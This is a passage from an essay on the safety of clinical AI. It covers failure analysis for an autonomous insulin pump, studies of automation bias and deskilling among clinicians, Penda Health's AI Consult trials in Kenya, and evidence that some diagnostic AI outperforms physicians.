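The procedure Furniss proposes in the Human Reliability post extends SHERPA. It lists human and AI steps together and divides failures into three classes. Analysts would also mark where information passes between people and the AI, and look for conditions that make failures likely. Some of these conditions matter particularly with AI, such as how rarely people have to intervene, how difficult it is to take over, and whether staff can tell when the system has partly failed.

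For the insulin pump, the analysis might begin like this, with each failure labelled by its class:

| Step | Responsible | Possible failure | Condition that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order insulin | Doctor | Design: the pump blocks an urgent dose | No doctor free, no usable override |
| Predict the patient's needs | Pump | AI: it misreads the effect of unrecorded glucose | Staff give drugs outside the linked system |
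| Change the rate | Pump | AI: the dose is wrong but within the limits | Wide limits, an unusual patient |
| Watch the patient and pump | Nurse | Interaction: the nurse misses the wrong dose | Long periods without faults, work away from the bedside |
| Take over | Nurse | Interaction: the nurse acts too late | A late alert, little recent practice |

In Furniss's general example, an operator confirms or overrides each adjustment before the AI carries it out, but the level 5 pump has no such step. Writing out the list makes this obvious, and a designer might then require confirmation for unusually large changes.

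It is less clear that the extended method predicts failures well. Furniss cites no study in which analysts applied it to an AI system and compared their predictions with what later went wrong. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists ordinary SHERPA as a risk method relevant to people who supervise ships from shore, but that is not a test of the extension. Furniss also has a commercial interest in the extended method. His post ends by inviting companies to contact the firm about such analyses, and Human Reliability says he led the development of its training academy.

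Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), who work outside the firm, raise doubts about the wider family of methods in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who hardly ever act but must suddenly take control. Furniss's list of conditions covers this problem but gives no way to measure how much worse people perform. Skogstad and colleagues also argue that a system which keeps learning will quickly make any analysis of it out of date. This objection applies only partly to the insulin pump, because the pump adapts within programmed limits and an analyst can examine the highest and lowest doses that those limits allow. If the manufacturer changed the limits or the way the pump learns, the hospital would have to repeat the analysis.

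## What experiments and clinical trials say about the argument

A failure analysis can suggest that a nurse may miss a wrong dose, but only an experiment or a trial can show how often people make such mistakes. The 2019 paper relied on a few experiments, all of which used older software or took place outside medicine.

In one study, clinicians who were not cardiologists read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Correct advice from a computer made their readings more accurate, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 56% to 48%. In a study of electronic prescribing, the software reduced errors when it worked properly, but prescribers made about a third more errors when it missed a problem or gave wrong advice.

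These studies are good evidence that a faulty aid can be worse than none, but whether the aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. If the computer misread one tracing in a hundred, a drop of 8 percentage points in accuracy on those tracings would mean only 8 fewer correct readings in 10,000, and its help with the rest could easily outweigh that.

The paper also cited an experiment in which researchers told 49 experienced drivers about the limits of a partly autonomous car, then had them make a 30-minute commute in it for a week. By the end, most of the drivers had stopped watching the road and spent about 80% of their time on their phones or reading. This is quite relevant to a nurse supervising the insulin pump, who may also go days without having to intervene. It is much less relevant to a doctor who asks an AI system for a second opinion, because the doctor is already thinking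 about the case.

### Wrong advice from newer AI

Researchers in Pakistan ran a more direct test in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomised trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half the physicians.

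The physicians who got altered advice on some cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice. Use of the model was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the first group scored about 23 percentage points lower on the altered ones.

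That is a large effect, but no hospital would knowingly buy a system that was wrong half the time. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

In an experiment closer to Furniss's own setting, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. In some cases, they first saw an AI system's estimate of the risk of an emergency. The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the system's best estimates than without it, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones.

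The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses working alone found easy, and nurses who saw its advice tended to go along with its mistakes. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would not have revealed this. The result is probably the most direct experimental support for Furniss and Sujan's central claim, but the figures describe the best and worst advice rather than the average, and most participants were students reading old records. The researchers are also developing software for this kind of joint testing, so they have an interest in showing that hospitals need it.

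Furniss and his co-authors had suggested explanations and training as remedies for the insulin pump. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained, but this was not enough to protect them. Because the study had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the training helped a little. A review of 45 studies found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in an AI system but may also lead them to trust wrong recommendations, according to Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026). *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

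Citations can mislead in the same way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

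Even so, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians resisted the model's wrong answers about as often as they adopted its right ones, so they were not deferring blindly. Answering alone first may have helped them resist, but physicians in a busy clinic might not have time for that.

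The harm from automation bias can be very small when the system is accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its prediction in 32 observations, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. Automation bias clearly still occurs with modern AI, but a hospital can't estimate how much harm it will do without knowing how often the system is wrong and which errors its staff would catch.

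### Whether clinicians lose skill

The 2019 paper also warned that clinicians might lose skills they no longer practised. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

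The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that reports these figures, notes that the study covered 1,443 procedures and was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been changing anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The team followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. The six experienced endoscopists had a rate of 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.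 The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, and their later rate of 36.3% was not significantly different from their starting rate.

The Norwegian study is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. It included so few endoscopists that the margin of error for the experienced group allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. It also did not count growths under 5 mm. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI helps particularly with very small growths, so endoscopists might have become worse at finding those without any change in the Norwegian figures. The same review finds consistent evidence from randomised trials that AI raises detection while doctors are using it, though nobody yet knows whether this reduces deaths from cancer. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning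 and not deskilling*, also calls that study's results reassuring.

Research on pilots may indicate which skills are most at risk from automation. Sujan and colleagues cited a 2014 experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. If clinicians are similar, a nurse who has supervised an autonomous pump for a year might still program an ordinary one correctly but be slower to work out why a patient's blood sugar is falling.

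### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI in ordinary care on a much larger scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2024 Penda gave the officers a language model that commented on a visit when they pressed a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

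Penda then redesigned the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background as the clinician fills in the electronic record. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician still makes the decision.

Much of the work went into fitting the tool to the patient's visit, and a score on medical exam questions would not have predicted the problems that came up. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Some clinicians wrote up their notes so late that the patient might already have collected the drugs when the warning appeared. By watching the tool in the clinics, Penda's staff also discovered that it slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier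 testing had not revealed.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool had some training but no further encouragement, and 35–40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as for colleagues who could not see the alerts.

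Penda made the tool faster and began to manage its introduction actively. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used it, managers coached individuals, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The effect on errors also changed:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction under active management (95% interval) |
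|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Penda used the same underlying model in both periods, so this strongly supports the view that an algorithm's value depends on the work around it. It is not conclusive, because the intervals overlap and Penda did not randomise the coaching. Clinicians were also gaining experience while Penda adjusted the software. The raters judged written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

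In a second trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that they randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that could be due to chance. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

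Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Better plans may not have changed outcomes much because few patients were doing badly to begin with. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, so it resembled Penda's first month more than the managed period. The obvious next test would be to randomise clinics to active management and measure patients' health, which nobody has done.

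Ignoring good advice seems to have been a much bigger problem in the trial's clinics than accepting bad advice, which is the usual worry about automation bias. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20%, and the panel thought that 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Penda's coaching addressed this, but when managers rank clinicians on unresolved alerts, clinicians also have a reason to accept the 4% of advice that the panel rated as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

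Neither study provides evidence about handover. Korom and colleagues excluded visits in which a patient passed between a clinician with the tool and one without it, usually at a change of shift, and Agweyu and colleagues excluded similar cases. This avoided mixing the groups being compared, but it also removed some of the moments that Furniss and Sujan consider most dangerous.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

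All of these arrangements leave the final decision to a clinician, and it is increasingly hard to assume that this is safer. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. A physician who can overrule such a system will sometimes catch an error, but may more often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

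Trials of physicians working with AI give this objection some support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found that it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians improved with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians using AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

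If a health service spends two years studying how a good system affects its staff, its patients go without the system's benefits during that time. Korom and colleagues estimate, for example, that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda.

Furniss and Sujan have a good answer to part of this. A simulated patient gives the system the information it asks for and doesn't miss a follow-up appointment. In Nairobi, Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests its clinics could not perform. Better treatment plans did not produce a measurable improvement in patients' health within two weeks. A hospital that let an AI system diagnose alone would still need somebody to examine the patient, give the drugs, pass information to the next shift and take responsibility if nobody acted on a correct diagnosis. None of these trials measured accountability, so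 that part of the answer rests on argument rather than evidence.

Furniss and Sujan's case also doesn't depend on having a clinician approve every decision. Bainbridge had already warned against relying on people to watch for rare faults, and AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. If a trial showed that patients did better when the AI made a certain decision alone, Furniss and Sujan would have no reason to insist on a human check, but they would want to know what happened to the rest of the work.

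The objection is still strong for narrow tasks where the record contains nearly everything that matters, such as a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis. It is also strong where the alternative is no doctor at all. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the Kenyan results may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better.

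A hospital cannot reasonably demand proof that a system prevents deaths before using it. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial able to detect modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission might need more than 100,000 patients. But a hospital can still study the whole system while some clinicians use it. Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians, recorded the alerts that the other half would have seen, and had a useful comparison in 11 weeks.

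### What UK standards require

In 2020 Sujan, Furniss and their co-authors named ISO 14971, an international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, and NHS Digital's clinical safety standards as starting points for assuring the safety of medical AI in the UK. They wrote that these standards dealt mainly with technical matters and did not cover human factors or how a service works. If so, a developer could meet them without showing how clinicians performed with its product on a working ward. They also wrote that many companies entering the market had no background in safety-critical engineering and might not know even the existing guidance. They called on the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors and NHSX, then a new national body for health technology, to develop more guidance, and they wanted public money for rigorous evaluation as well as for building AI. The rules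 may have changed since then, so their assessment doesn't establish what UK regulators require in December 2026.
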